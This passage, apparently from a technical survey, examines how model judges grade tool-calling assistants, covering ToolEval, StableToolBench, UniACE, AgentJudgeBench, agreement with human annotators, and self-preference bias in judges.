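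The win rate compares two solutions to the same request. A passed solution beats a failed one automatically. If both passed or both failed, ChatGPT chooses between them by six criteria:

- how much of the necessary information the answer contains
- whether it describes accurately what the model did
- how well it explains a failure
- how many milestones the model reached
- how many potentially useful tools it tried (more is better)
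- how few calls it repeated

A tie counts as half a win for each side. For example, when ChatGPT used a search method that let it back up and try another path, it won 56.9% of its comparisons with plain ChatGPT and tied 14.7%, which gives a win rate of about 64%.

The criteria suit requests for information, where trying another source is harmless, but fit actions badly. A model that books two tables at Luigi's and reports "Your table is booked" may well pass, since the answer seems to resolve the request. In a comparison, the second booking would count against it only as a repeated call, just like looking up the weather twice.

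### StableToolBench: a stronger judge and a fixed list of tasks

Some months after its release, the benchmark no longer gave the same results. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on one group of requests. The pass rate of the model trained by Qin and colleagues, when run with backtracking, fell from 57.0% to 34.0%. One cause was that only 44.4% of the services still worked.

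The judge was another cause. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 three times with a single line of reasoning and three times with backtracking, always on the same 200 requests, and had GPT-3.5 grade the results:

| | Requests judged unsolvable | Answers judged solved | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single line of reasoning | 23, 29, 40 | 19, 16, 20 | 33.0%, 31.5%, 37.5% |
| With backtracking | 68, 59, 54 | 17, 20, 22 | 50.5%, 46.5%, 55.0% |

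Most of backtracking's apparent gain of about 17 points in pass rate comes from the judge labeling more requests unsolvable. In the version of ToolEval that Guo and colleagues describe, an unsolvable request passes automatically. The number of unsolvable requests should have been the same in every row because the requests were the same, and the number of answers judged solved hardly rose. Perhaps a long record of failed attempts makes a request look impossible.

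Descriptions of ToolEval also differ in how they treat unsolvable requests. Under Qin and colleagues' rules, an invented answer to an unsolvable request fails. According to *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024), which tested a training method on the benchmark's second version, the judge first checks whether the solution succeeded and considers solvability only if it didn't. An unsuccessful attempt at an unsolvable request then counts as a pass. The paper also found that absolute pass rates depended heavily on the version of GPT. A ToolBench pass rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the version of the rules and the name of the judge.

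Guo and colleagues made three changes. They determined in advance which requests were solvable by having GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 each classify all 1,100, and kept the 765 that enough of the models classified as solvable as the new test. They replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 Turbo for every verdict because their human annotators had found GPT-3.5 too inaccurate. They also stored the outputs of real services and used GPT-4 Turbo to simulate services that no longer worked.

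On the fixed list, the pass rate depends only on the answer. The paper gives 1 point for "solved", 0.5 for "unsolved" and 0 for "unsure". The last two scores are presumably swapped, because as printed a failed answer earns more than a doubtful one. For a model with 50 solved, 30 unsolved and 20 unsure answers, the printed rule gives 65% and the likely intended rule gives 60%.

The new design also has drawbacks. Its filter removes requests that lack necessary information, such as a request for directions that doesn't name the restaurant, so the benchmark no longer tests whether a model asks a question when a good assistant should. Guo and colleagues also tell the service simulator to produce useful content even when the real examples it is given are mostly errors. A simulated booking tool might therefore confirm a table at a restaurant that doesn't exist, and the judge would receive a record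 of a successful booking.

### The judges of 2025 and 2026

These three designs are now mainly of historical interest, and so are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. *UniACE* uses Gemini-3-Flash by default and tests GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B as alternatives. Verma and colleagues compare six judges, among them GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Pro, QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The last two have open weights, so a laboratory can keep a copy and run the same judge years later. When a company hosts the judge, it can change the model behind the name, a risk that Guo and colleagues raised about GPT-4 Turbo.

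Developers no longer have to write a judge from scratch either. MLflow's *ToolCallCorrectness Judge*, a component of an open-source toolkit for testing applications built on models, has three modes:

| Mode | Who compares | What the call has to match |
|---|---|---|
| No expected calls | A model of the developer's choice | The request and the available tools |
| Expected calls, fuzzy (the default) | The same model | The meaning of the expected calls |
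| Expected calls, exact | Ordinary code | The names and arguments of the expected calls |

The result is "yes" or "no" with a written explanation. A developer can also require a particular order, or list only the names of the expected tools and leave their arguments unspecified.

Exact mode uses no model, even though the tool is called a judge. It is stricter than the Berkeley checker in one way, because it allows only one expected value for each argument instead of a list of alternatives. In MLflow's own example, the user asks about San Francisco and the expected location is "San Francisco, CA". A call with `location="San Francisco"` fails in exact mode, while in fuzzy mode the model decides whether it passes. Reports of a score from this tool should name the mode as well as the judge.

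### UniACE: a prompt in place of a checker

*UniACE* runs seven existing benchmarks in one framework. On one of them, the Berkeley leaderboard, its judge has to imitate the tree check.

Its prompt for the database tasks of AgentBench, another of the seven, gives the judge the instruction, the expected outcome, the model's final output and a record of the run, and asks for a score of 0 or 1. If the expected outcome is a database query, the record must contain the same query, ignoring capitalization and spacing, the query must have run without an error, and the final output must reflect its result. A few lines of code could test the first two conditions without mistakes. The judge is useful only for the third, but it decides all three. Under the first condition, it should also reject a different query that returns the same answer.

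Types are the clearest case where a model judge and the Berkeley checker can disagree. The checker always rejects `party_size="4"` and has fixed exceptions for decimals and variable names. A judge applies such rules only to the extent that its prompt states them and it detects the quotation marks. If the prompt requires values to "match", the judge could reasonably treat "4" and 4 as equal. If the prompt allows values that software could convert, B should pass, because the judge is then applying a different rule from the checker's. The two also differ on reordered lists, which *UniACE* accepts for some tools.

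The published scores differ by far more than these rules could explain:

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B: leaderboard | Qwen3-30B-A3B: *UniACE* | Gemini-2.5-Flash: leaderboard | Gemini-2.5-Flash: *UniACE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-live calls | 85.8% | 69.7% | 85.0% | 79.3% |
| Live calls | 77.9% | 80.6% | 74.4% | 77.6% |
| Irrelevance | 79.9% | 79.8% | 93.7% | 77.7% |
| Relevance | 81.3% | 37.5% | 75.0% | 81.3% |

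On non-live calls, Qwen leads by 0.8 points on the leaderboard and trails by 9.6 in *UniACE*. (The relevance scores are all multiples of one sixteenth, so that category probably contains only 16 requests, and Qwen's fall there amounts to seven of them.)

*UniACE* attributes such shifts to the harness, the software that prompts the model and runs its calls. In its harness, a model works in a loop of up to 20 steps and sees what each tool returns, even for requests that the leaderboard treats as a single response. A model that gets an error and tries again has made two calls where the reference has one. But the grader changed along with the harness, so the table can't show how much each contributed. To separate their effects, someone would have to run the Berkeley checker and the judge on the same recorded calls. Until then, *UniACE* scores aren't directly comparable with leaderboard scores,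 even though both are labeled BFCL.

### A judge prompt for the booking

The following prompt grades the booking at Luigi's against a reference:

```
Grade one attempt by an assistant to carry out a user's request.

Request:         {request}
Date of request: {date}
Tool schema:     {schema}
Reference call:  {reference}   (correct, but others may be too)
Attempt:         {calls}

1. Each call must fit the schema, including the type of every value.
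2. The restaurant, date, time and party size must mean the same as
   in the request. Ignore a spelling difference unless it could
   point to another restaurant.
3. An optional argument may be added if its content comes from
   the request.
4. The attempt must not do anything the user did not ask for.

If the reference contradicts the request, follow the request.

Give your reasoning in two or three sentences. Then write one line
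of JSON:
{"verdict": "pass", "fail" or "unsure", "broken_rule": 0 to 4,
 "reference_wrong": true or false}
```

The reasoning comes before the verdict, and the last field gives the judge a way to report a faulty reference. The rules lead to these results:

| | What the rubric requires | What it leaves to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| A: arguments in another order | Pass, as no rule concerns their order | Nothing |
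| B: `party_size="4"` | Fail under rule 1 | Nothing |
| C: `restaurant="Luigis"` | Depends on rule 2 | Whether another restaurant could have that name |
| D: `notes="birthday"` added | Pass under rule 3 | Whether telling the restaurant conflicts with rule 4 |
| E: `date="2026-12-21"` | Fail under rule 2 | Nothing |
| F: the call made twice | Probably fail under rule 4 | Whether the second call makes a second booking |

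The judge only has to read carefully to grade A, B and E correctly, but it may still miss errors. Agarwal and colleagues stopped using their judge partly because it passed calls with subtly wrong values.

To grade C, the judge has to guess how the tool searches for a restaurant, because the prompt doesn't include that information and the schema describes the restaurant only as text. Adding the tool's list of restaurants would remove the guesswork. A rule that names must match exactly would too, but it would also reject harmless variants. F has a similar gap, which one more sentence could fill, for instance that a repeated call counts as a second action unless the schema specifies otherwise.

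Rules 3 and 4 conflict on D. Rule 3 is more specific, so a careful reader would accept the note, but a judge could argue that the user never asked for the restaurant to be told. The conflict is worse with `notes="birthday, please bring a cake"`, because the birthday comes from the request but the cake doesn't, and it might add to the bill. Wording rule 4 as "anything beyond the calls that rules 1 to 3 allow" would resolve the conflict on D but would still leave it unclear whether to accept the cake request.

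To grade without a reference, one can delete the reference line, the sentence about contradictions and the last field. The required results for the six bookings stay the same, because this request states every value. To have the judge choose between two solutions, one must add a second attempt and a new question to the prompt. A and D can both pass under these rules, which don't rank passing solutions. A developer who wants the note would have to add that preference, and should then show the judge each pair in both orders, because Verma and colleagues list favoring one position among the known biases of model judges.

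## How closely model judges agree with people and with fixed rules

Human grading is so slow that studies comparing a model judge with people rarely cover more than about a hundred cases. A comparison with a deterministic scorer can cover hundreds of thousands of verdicts, but when the scorer is wrong, the judge's correct verdict is counted as an error.

### Agreement with people

Most benchmarks that use a judge report its agreement with people as a single figure. Verma and colleagues cite 87.1% agreement between ChatGPT and people for ToolLLM's pass rate, and 88% to 96% for GeoBenchX, a test of mapping tasks graded by a panel of three judges.

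Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, study how models perform when a request lacks information or a tool is missing. Their judge, GPT-4o, reads the request, the tools' outputs and the final answer, and passes or fails the answer by a majority of five votes. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, divide each task into subgoals, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and use GPT-4.1 to judge whether the assistant reached each one. Ma and colleagues use Claude 4.5 Sonnet to grade whole conversations and, separately, the model that plays the user.

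| | Judge | What one verdict covers | Cases | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM, cited by Verma and colleagues | ChatGPT | A solution | – | 87.1% | – |
| Treviño and colleagues | GPT-4o | A final answer | 95 | 83.2% | – |
| Chong and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | One subgoal | 27 to 42 in each of eight tests | – | 0.60 to 0.94 |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | A conversation | 100 | 86% | 0.709 |
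| Ma and colleagues | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | The simulated user | 100 | 77% | 0.142 |

The table doesn't support any ranking of its rows, even though it may seem to show that ChatGPT in 2023 was a better judge than GPT-4o in 2025.

The mix of good and bad cases is one reason. In the last row, people approved of the simulated user in 90 of the 100 conversations. A judge that approved every conversation without reading it would have agreed with them 90% of the time, above Claude's 77%. Treviño and colleagues give no kappa, but their judge passed 68% of GPT-4o's answers on the full set of ordinary requests. If people also passed 68% of the 95, chance agreement would be 56% and kappa about 0.61.

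The rows also count different things. A verdict on one subgoal is easier to get right than a verdict on a whole task. If a judge has an independent 95% chance of being right about each of a task's four subgoals, it has only an 81% chance of being right about all four. Chong and colleagues also counted every subgoal that their annotators found ambiguous as agreement, which can only raise the figure. Their two lowest kappas, 0.71 and 0.60, come from GPT-4.1 judging its own conversations, but each test had only about 40 subgoals, so a few verdicts can change kappa substantially.

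All 95 answers in the GPT-4o test came from GPT-4o itself, on requests with nothing missing. The benchmark is mainly about requests with something missing, and nobody checked the judge on those, where it has to decide whether an assistant without the right tool was correct to stop. With only 95 cases, the 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 74% to 89%, and includes both ToolLLM's 87.1% and the 86% in the fourth row.

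### Four judges and three annotators

The most informative human study is by Ma and colleagues. Their benchmark, MM-ToolSandBox, tests assistants that act on photos, documents and screenshots, for example by reading prices off product pictures and filling a shopping cart. Three experts each graded the same 100 conversations, 20 from each of five tested models or settings, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They used the same instructions and list of database changes as the judge, so the study measures whether a judge applies the rubric as people do but can't show whether the rubric is good.

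Any two annotators agreed on 89% of the conversations on average (kappa 0.78). From that figure one can work out that all three agreed on 84 conversations and split two to one on the other 16. The majority passed 44 conversations and failed 56, and four judges compare with the majority as follows:

| Judge | False acceptances (of 56) | False rejections (of 44) | Conversations passed | Raw agreement | Kappa |
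|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 10 | 3 | 51 | 87% | 0.741 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2 | 12 | 34 | 86% | 0.709 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 46 | 84% | 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 18 | 28 | 80% | 0.578 |

The top two judges, Qwen and Claude, differ by only one conversation in raw agreement with people, which is too small a gap to matter, but Qwen errs by being too lenient and Claude by being too strict. Gemini agrees with people less often than either, yet its pass rate of 46% is the closest to the human pass rate because its wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancel out. Gemini might therefore suit someone who wants an accurate average score, but Claude is the better choice for someone who needs to trust each individual pass.

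Ma and colleagues chose Claude for that reason and note that their published success rates are probably too low. On the full benchmark, the best assistant, Claude 4.5 Opus, succeeds in 48.8% of tasks when Claude 4.5 Sonnet is the judge, 53.5% with Gemini and 58.5% with Qwen. But the choice of judge hardly changes the order of the ten assistants (the rank correlations are 0.95 to 0.99).

Repeating the judgement doesn't reveal this kind of error. The Claude judge's average scores from three runs over the same conversations had a standard deviation below one point, but on the sample it passed ten fewer conversations than people did.

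The benchmark also has a deterministic end-state score, which gives partial credit for each database record that matches the expected one. The judge and this score often disagree. Among conversations with a state score of at least 0.8 out of 1, the judge failed 52% of GPT-5.4's and 48% of Claude 4.5 Opus's. GPT-5.4 has the higher average state score (0.865 against 0.848) but the lower success rate (41.5% against 48.8%). This disagreement isn't evidence that either measure is broken, because a misread name lowers a partial-credit score only slightly, while the judge's rubric requires it to fail the whole conversation. Comparing a judge with fixed rules tests the judge only if both measure the same thing.

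### AgentJudgeBench: 3,808 tasks and a fixed yardstick

Verma and colleagues designed AgentJudgeBench to meet that condition. A pipeline of language models wrote 3,808 tasks from 15 business areas, such as IT support and energy grids, and a program checked each reference. Each task offers 8 to 19 tools, and its reference uses 2 to 5 of them. The tasks cover six dependency patterns, including chains, parallel branches and the "fan-in" pattern of the taxi booking, where two lookups feed a third call.

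Each task comes in three increasingly vague wordings (easy, medium and hard) with the same reference. Five models, from SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, attempted the tasks. Six judges graded every readable attempt twice, once with the reference in the prompt and once without, producing 321,648 pairs of gradings.

The deterministic scorer is the one that gave full marks to the booking on the wrong date. Its four scores run from 0 to 1:

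```
tools      1 - (extra tools + missing tools) / tools in the reference,
           but never below 0
arguments  average over the model's calls: 1 for matching names, 0.5 with
           extras, 0 if a name is missing or the tool is not in the reference
order      positions with the same tool name / calls in the reference
coverage   reference tools that the model used / tools in the reference
```

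The judge answers the same four questions with 0, 0.5 or 1. If *p* is the scorer's value and *j* the judge's, the match on one question is

1 − |*p* − *j*|,

and *alignment* is the average match over the four questions and all tasks, as a percentage.

Under this formula, a judge that gives full marks to every attempt has a match of 1 − |*p* − 1| = *p*, so its alignment equals the tested model's average score. If a model scores 84%, a judge that gives full marks without reading the attempts is 84% aligned on it. A judge also can't always reach 100%. When the scorer's value is 2/3, the closest available verdict is 0.5, for a match of 0.83.

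The prompts also forbid judges from evaluating argument values, which the scorer ignores too. AgentJudgeBench therefore doesn't test whether judges notice subtly wrong values.

### A harmless swap, scored

One of the study's examples shows how alignment and accuracy can differ. A user who normally makes five transactions and spends $312.50 a day has spent $184.73 at 9:45 a.m. and asks how unusual the purchase is. The first of the reference's three calls measures how unusual the time is, the second measures how unusual the amount is, and the third combines the two results.

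Llama-3.3-70B made the same three calls but calculated the amount deviation before the time deviation. The swap is harmless because neither calculation needs the other's result. The scorer compares calls position by position and finds a match only in third place, so it gives 1/3 for order and 1 for everything else. The judge QwQ-32B gave full marks throughout, explaining that the plan calculates both deviations before combining them.

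| Judge's verdict on order | Match on order | Alignment for the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logical) | 0.33 | 83.3% |
| 0.5 (minor fault) | 0.83 | 95.8% |
| 0 (illogical) | 0.67 | 91.7% |

QwQ's verdict follows the rubric in its prompt, under which the order should be logical and prerequisites should come first. Yet it gets the lowest alignment of the three, and a judge that called this sensible plan illogical would have scored higher. Verma and colleagues consider both readings of "order" defensible, so a lower score in their tables may mean either that the judge is worse or that it treats interchangeable steps as interchangeable.

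### Harder requests and the 77–82% band

Alignment falls as the wording gets vaguer. These are averages over the six judges and five tested models:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the reference | 88.9% | 85.8% | 80.9% | 8.0 points |
| Without the reference | 90.5% | 86.5% | 78.6% | 11.9 points |

Verma and colleagues report that alignment falls about one and a half times as much without the reference. More surprisingly, alignment on easy and medium requests is slightly higher without it, so on average the reference helps only with hard requests.

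Some of the fall may come from the tasks. Three models checked 198 of the rewritten requests. All three rated the hard wording harder than the medium for 94% of these, but the medium harder than the easy for only 58%. For 46 of the 198, at least one checker, usually GPT-5.4, marked the hard wording as no longer calling for the same tool calls. If GPT-5.4 was right about even half of those, roughly a tenth of the hard requests have a doubtful reference, and a judge that disagrees with the scorer on those requests may be correct.

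The study's most quoted result is that on hard requests without a reference, all six judges converge on a band of 77% to 82%, whatever their size. Half of the 30 cells fall outside it (in bold):

| Tested model | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | GPT-OSS-120B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-5.4 | Full marks for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | **84.0** | **84.4** | **84.5** | **83.3** | **84.6** | **84.6** | 84.5 |
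| Qwen3-32B | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.7 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 78.6 | 81.2 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | **75.9** | **76.6** | **76.6** | 77.1 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 74.4 |
| SmolLM3-3B | **69.0** | **69.7** | **69.7** | **71.2** | **70.8** | **73.3** | 65.5 |

The band holds when each judge's results are averaged over the five tested models, which gives 77.9% to 79.7%. For each tested model, the judges are within about four points of each other. But results differ by up to 15 points between tested models, so there isn't one ceiling.

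The last column shows the tested model's own score, which is also the alignment a judge would get by approving every attempt. The six judges do no better than this for Llama-3.3-70B, and only one or two points better for Qwen3-32B. They add more for the other three models, up to about eight points for GPT-5.4's attempts. The two sets of figures may weight the dependency patterns differently, which can shift an average by up to 1.5 points. The judges' prompt requires every score to default to 1.0 unless there is a clear structural fault, and the judges seem to have found few such faults on vague requests. That explains why a judge's size makes so little difference, and why an average of all six judges, at 79.5%, is no better than the best single one.

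Verma and colleagues tested this by changing the default to 0.5. Alignment rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B and 4.1 for Llama-3.1-8B, but by no more than 1 point for the other three models. They conclude that task difficulty limits alignment for capable models. However, the new averages for all five models are within about 0.1 points of the averages *with* the reference under the ordinary prompt (84.7% and 84.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, 76.2% and 76.2% for SmolLM3-3B). This could be a coincidence, but because it happens for all five models, it is worth ruling out a mix-up of the two conditions before relying on the result.

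When given the reference, two judges gave the same verdict 79.1% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.42. QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B agreed most (0.61). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B agreed least (0.23), mostly because GPT-OSS-20B gave half marks where Claude gave full marks. Without the reference, raw agreement rose to 92.6% and kappa to 0.56, but this was because the judges more often gave everything a 1, not because they had become more reliable.

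### Does the reference mislead some judges?

The effect of the reference depends on the judge. Averaged over all tested models and wordings, alignment was:

| Judge | With the reference | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 88.0% | 85.2% | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 84.9% | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% | 85.4% | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 84.0% | 84.4% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.7% | 85.9% | −1.2 |
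| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 81.7% | 85.3% | −3.6 |

The published losses of 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini match an average that excludes GPT-5.4's attempts. The reference helps GPT-5.4 by about a point on hard requests, so its overall loss comes from the easier ones.

Verma and colleagues attribute the two losses to anchoring, a judge's tendency to lean on the reference instead of checking the prediction. They say the judges treat the reference's order as the only correct one and mark down equivalent sequences. The order score does change the most, with Gemini's match with the scorer falling from 80.4% to 64.2% and GPT-5.4's from 80.7% to 72.3%.

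But the scorer also counts only the reference order as correct, so a judge that started doing the same should move closer to the scorer. To move further away, it would have to penalize deviations even more than the scorer does, or mark down sequences that follow the reference order.

The published averages confirm that Gemini was too strict compared with the scorer. On easy requests, a judge that gave Llama-3.3-70B full marks for everything would be 96.1% aligned with the scorer. A judge that erred only by being too generous would be at least as aligned, because its score on each question would be no further from the scorer's than full marks. Gemini with the reference reached 90.5%, so it must have scored some answers too low.

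Yet all three published case studies show Gemini being too generous. They come from 1,322 hard attempts that Verma and colleagues selected with a filter. The filter kept only attempts that Gemini, when given the reference, scored higher than the scorer did, so it couldn't have found cases where Gemini was too strict.

A user asks for the growth rate of bacteria in a cheese, a safe storage temperature and the shelf life. The model omits the shelf-life call, so the scorer gives 0.67 for order. Gemini gives 1 with the reference and 0.5 without it, but the lower score is for a redundant call. Gemini doesn't identify the omitted call either time.

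The cloud bill is the clearest of the three cases. One call needs a predicted trend that no earlier call supplies. Gemini flags this when it judges without the reference, but when given the reference, it describes the two steps as independent and gives full marks.

In the power grid case, the reference uses two tools and the model uses three. The study reports the scorer's coverage score as 0.67 and gives the extra call as the reason. But the study's own formula for coverage ignores extra calls, so if both reference tools are present, the score should be 1, and Gemini's verdict of 1 would be right.

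A better test of anchoring is to give the judge a wrong reference. For Llama-3.3-70B's attempts, Verma and colleagues replaced the reference with one from an unrelated task that has the same dependency pattern:

| Judge | Wording | Right reference | No reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Easy | 96.6% | 95.6% | 95.5% |
| | Medium | 92.3% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| | Hard | 84.6% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
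| Gemini-2.5-Pro | Easy | 90.7% | 95.7% | 92.5% |
| | Medium | 86.4% | 92.1% | 86.4% |
| | Hard | 78.9% | 84.6% | 78.9% |

The table shows that Gemini is stricter whenever the prompt contains a reference, and that the content of the reference hardly matters. This is a real fault in a judge, but a different one from copying the reference. The paper treats the results as proof that Gemini anchors to any reference, while QwQ reasons independently when the reference makes no sense. But if a judge trusted a reference about bacteria in cheese when the request was about a cloud bill, it should find every tool wrong, and its alignment should collapse. Gemini's alignment didn't change at all on medium and hard requests.

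The reference itself may not be the cause, because the two prompts also differ in other ways. The version with a reference tells the judge to assume that "the programmatic judge is the ground truth" and allows half marks for small deviations in the arguments. The version without one tells the judge to accept any tool that plausibly helps and to penalise extra arguments only if they are clearly invalid. Running the first prompt without its reference would separate the effect of the reference from that of the other instructions.

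QwQ's independence is also in doubt. A judge that gave every attempt full marks would score 96.1%, 92.5% and 84.5%, almost exactly QwQ's figures in all three columns, so the test can't distinguish careful reasoning from blanket approval. The test's figures also conflict with the main results. On the same hard attempts with the right reference, QwQ scores 84.6% in this test but 87.5% in the main results, and Gemini scores 78.9% but 82.2% in the main results. The right reference raises QwQ's score by 0.2 points in this test and by 3.1 points in the main results.

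### Rubric, reasoning and temperature

The rubric made the largest difference of the settings a developer can change. When Qwen3-32B judged Llama-3.3-70B with the reference, defining each of the four scores in the prompt raised alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points compared with only asking for an assessment. When QwQ-32B judged SmolLM3-3B, the same change raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones.

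These gains arise partly because the detailed rubric describes most of the scorer's rules, such as checking argument names and ignoring values, while the short prompt doesn't. A judge with the short prompt that marked down a wrong date would agree less with the scorer. The result shows that judges follow detailed instructions, but it doesn't show that their verdicts became more accurate.

Verma and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning hardly changed alignment, but they tested it only on QwQ-32B, over 24 combinations of tested model, wording and prompt. Temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies between runs, changed alignment by at most 0.6 points for one judge and 0.25 for another. Both results compare averages over thousands of tasks. Individual verdicts could have flipped in both directions without changing the average, and the study didn't count flips. The prompt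 also made full marks the default, which left little for extra reasoning to change.

Prometheus-2, a model trained to grade answers against a rubric, did worst, with 57% to 69% alignment. It used its own prompt with a five-point scale and one call per score, so converting between scales may explain part of the gap.

Verma and colleagues suggest GPT-OSS-20B for pipelines that need only a pass or fail verdict. Its alignment rises from 84.0% to 97.0% when they convert its verdicts to two levels. However, the conversion changes each 0.5 to match the scorer's value, so a 0.5 always counts as agreement. They acknowledge that this favours judges that often give 0.5. A developer who uses a judge because there is no scorer can't make this conversion, so the advantage disappears.

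### What people made of the scorer

Since the scorer is the yardstick, its own agreement with people matters most. Verma and colleagues drew 120 hard tasks, 20 for each dependency pattern, and deliberately included many with imperfect scores. One annotator per task saw the request, the tools, the model's calls, the reference and the four scores, and agreed or disagreed with each score:

| | Agreed | Disagreed | Agreement |
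|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 111 | 9 | 92.5% |
| Arguments | 99 | 21 | 82.5% |
| Order | 117 | 3 | 97.5% |
| Coverage | 118 | 2 | 98.3% |
| All | 445 | 35 | 92.7% |

About 16 of the 21 disagreements over arguments follow the same pattern as the birthday note. The model added an argument that the schema allows but the reference lacks, the scorer deducted half a mark, and the annotator saw nothing wrong. Several disagreements over tools involve near-duplicates, such as `validate_jurisdictional_limits` and `assess_jurisdictional_limits`, or extra calls that a reasonable assistant might make.

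The high figures for order and coverage may be too high, because the annotators could see the scores and it is easier to accept a score than to work one out. They objected to the order scores only three times in 120 tasks, which seems low for a scorer that penalises harmless swaps. Each task also had only one annotator, so there is no way to tell how often two people would have agreed.

The same 120 tasks allow a comparison of the judges with people. Verma and colleagues replaced the 35 disputed scores with corrected ones and recalculated each judge's alignment, with the reference in the prompt:

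| Judge | With the scorer | With people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.2% | 79.4% | −2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.1% | 74.5% | −3.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 74.3% | −8.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 71.2% | −7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.0% | 70.2% | −8.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.3% | 68.0% | −10.2 |

Taken at face value, the results show that every judge agrees less with people than with the scorer, and that the judge closest to the scorer isn't the one closest to people. On this basis, the paper recommends GPT-OSS-120B to anyone who cares about human opinion.

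The numbers can't be right as described, however, because changing 35 of 480 scores can move an average by at most 35/480, or 7.3 points, and four of the six differences are larger. The direction of the differences is also puzzling. Most of the corrections over arguments should raise a score, because the annotator accepted an extra argument. Under the judges' prompt, optional arguments never reduce the score, so those corrections should bring judges and people closer together. The annotators recorded only agreement or disagreement and a reason, and the paper doesn't explain how a disagreement became a new number. Smaller mismatches between the text and the table add to the doubt. The text puts QwQ-32B fourth by human verdicts and GPT-OSS-120B first by both standards, but in the table QwQ is third by human verdicts and first by the scorer's.

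GPT-OSS-120B may still be the judge that agrees most with people on these tasks, since it leads by almost five points. But that lead depends on the same recalculation, and the six judges in that recalculation graded only the structure of the calls.

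## Whether judges favour answers written by models

GPT-5.4 was both one of the six judges in the AgentJudgeBench study and one of the five models they graded. This overlap is common because developers want the strongest models as judges and want to know how good those models are. If a judge scores its own output too high, the ranking can be wrong even when most verdicts are right.

### Four preferences that look alike

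The term "self-preference" often covers several tendencies that call for different tests:

| Preference | Example | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| For the judge's own output | A judge passes its own double booking but fails another model's | The same mistake by another author |
| For the judge's model family | A large Qwen model passes a small Qwen model's double booking | The same calls, graded by judges from other families |
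| For model-written text | A judge prefers a model's description of Luigi's to the owner's | The choices of people who read the same two texts |
| For long or fluent text | A judge prefers a three-paragraph confirmation to one line | The same content at two lengths |

One reply can benefit from all four. A judge may also favour its own answers simply because they are better, which isn't a bias.

### The founding studies

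*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared how often six chatbots won when people judged and when models judged. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but both also favoured some of their competitors. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they had too little data to tell whether models favour their own answers, though later papers often cite the study as having established that they do.

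Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They used 2,000 news articles with summaries by people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4 picked out its own summary from a pair with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90%. Across the trained versions, those that recognised their own text better also preferred it more strongly.

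They also told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes with the names swapped. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection or for Llama 2.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4's choices with people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers, one of them GPT-4's own:

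| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the other |
|---|---|---|
| People chose GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People chose the other | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases in the first row but only 42.5% in the second. Wataoka and colleagues take the difference, 0.520, as the size of the bias. However, this measure is high for any model that usually wins. People chose GPT-4's answer 87.6% of the time. A judge that voted for it at random at that rate would agree with people in 87.6% of the first row and 12.4% of the second, a bias of 0.752 by this measure. The totals show a much smaller effect, since GPT-4 chose its own answer 2,012 times and people chose it 1,960 times, a difference of 2.3 percentage points.

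### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

Wataoka and colleagues suggest that a judge may favour its own output without recognising it. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model, and a model's own output has low perplexity because the model generates it from words to which it assigns high probability. If judges favour text with low perplexity, they will favour their own output and any text that resembles it.

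Judges may favour their own answers because those answers have low perplexity. Wataoka and colleagues tested this by comparing judges' own answers with other models' answers of the same perplexity. For four of six open models, authorship made no significant difference in this comparison, and most of the six favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. The researchers couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, which had the highest self-preference score, so the explanation remains untested for that judge.

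A third possible cause is that a model makes the same mistake when answering and when grading. A model that wrongly interprets "next Friday" as the 18th will book the 18th, and will probably repeat the error when it grades the booking. This inflates the model's own score, but it isn't favouritism, because the model would accept the same error from any other model.

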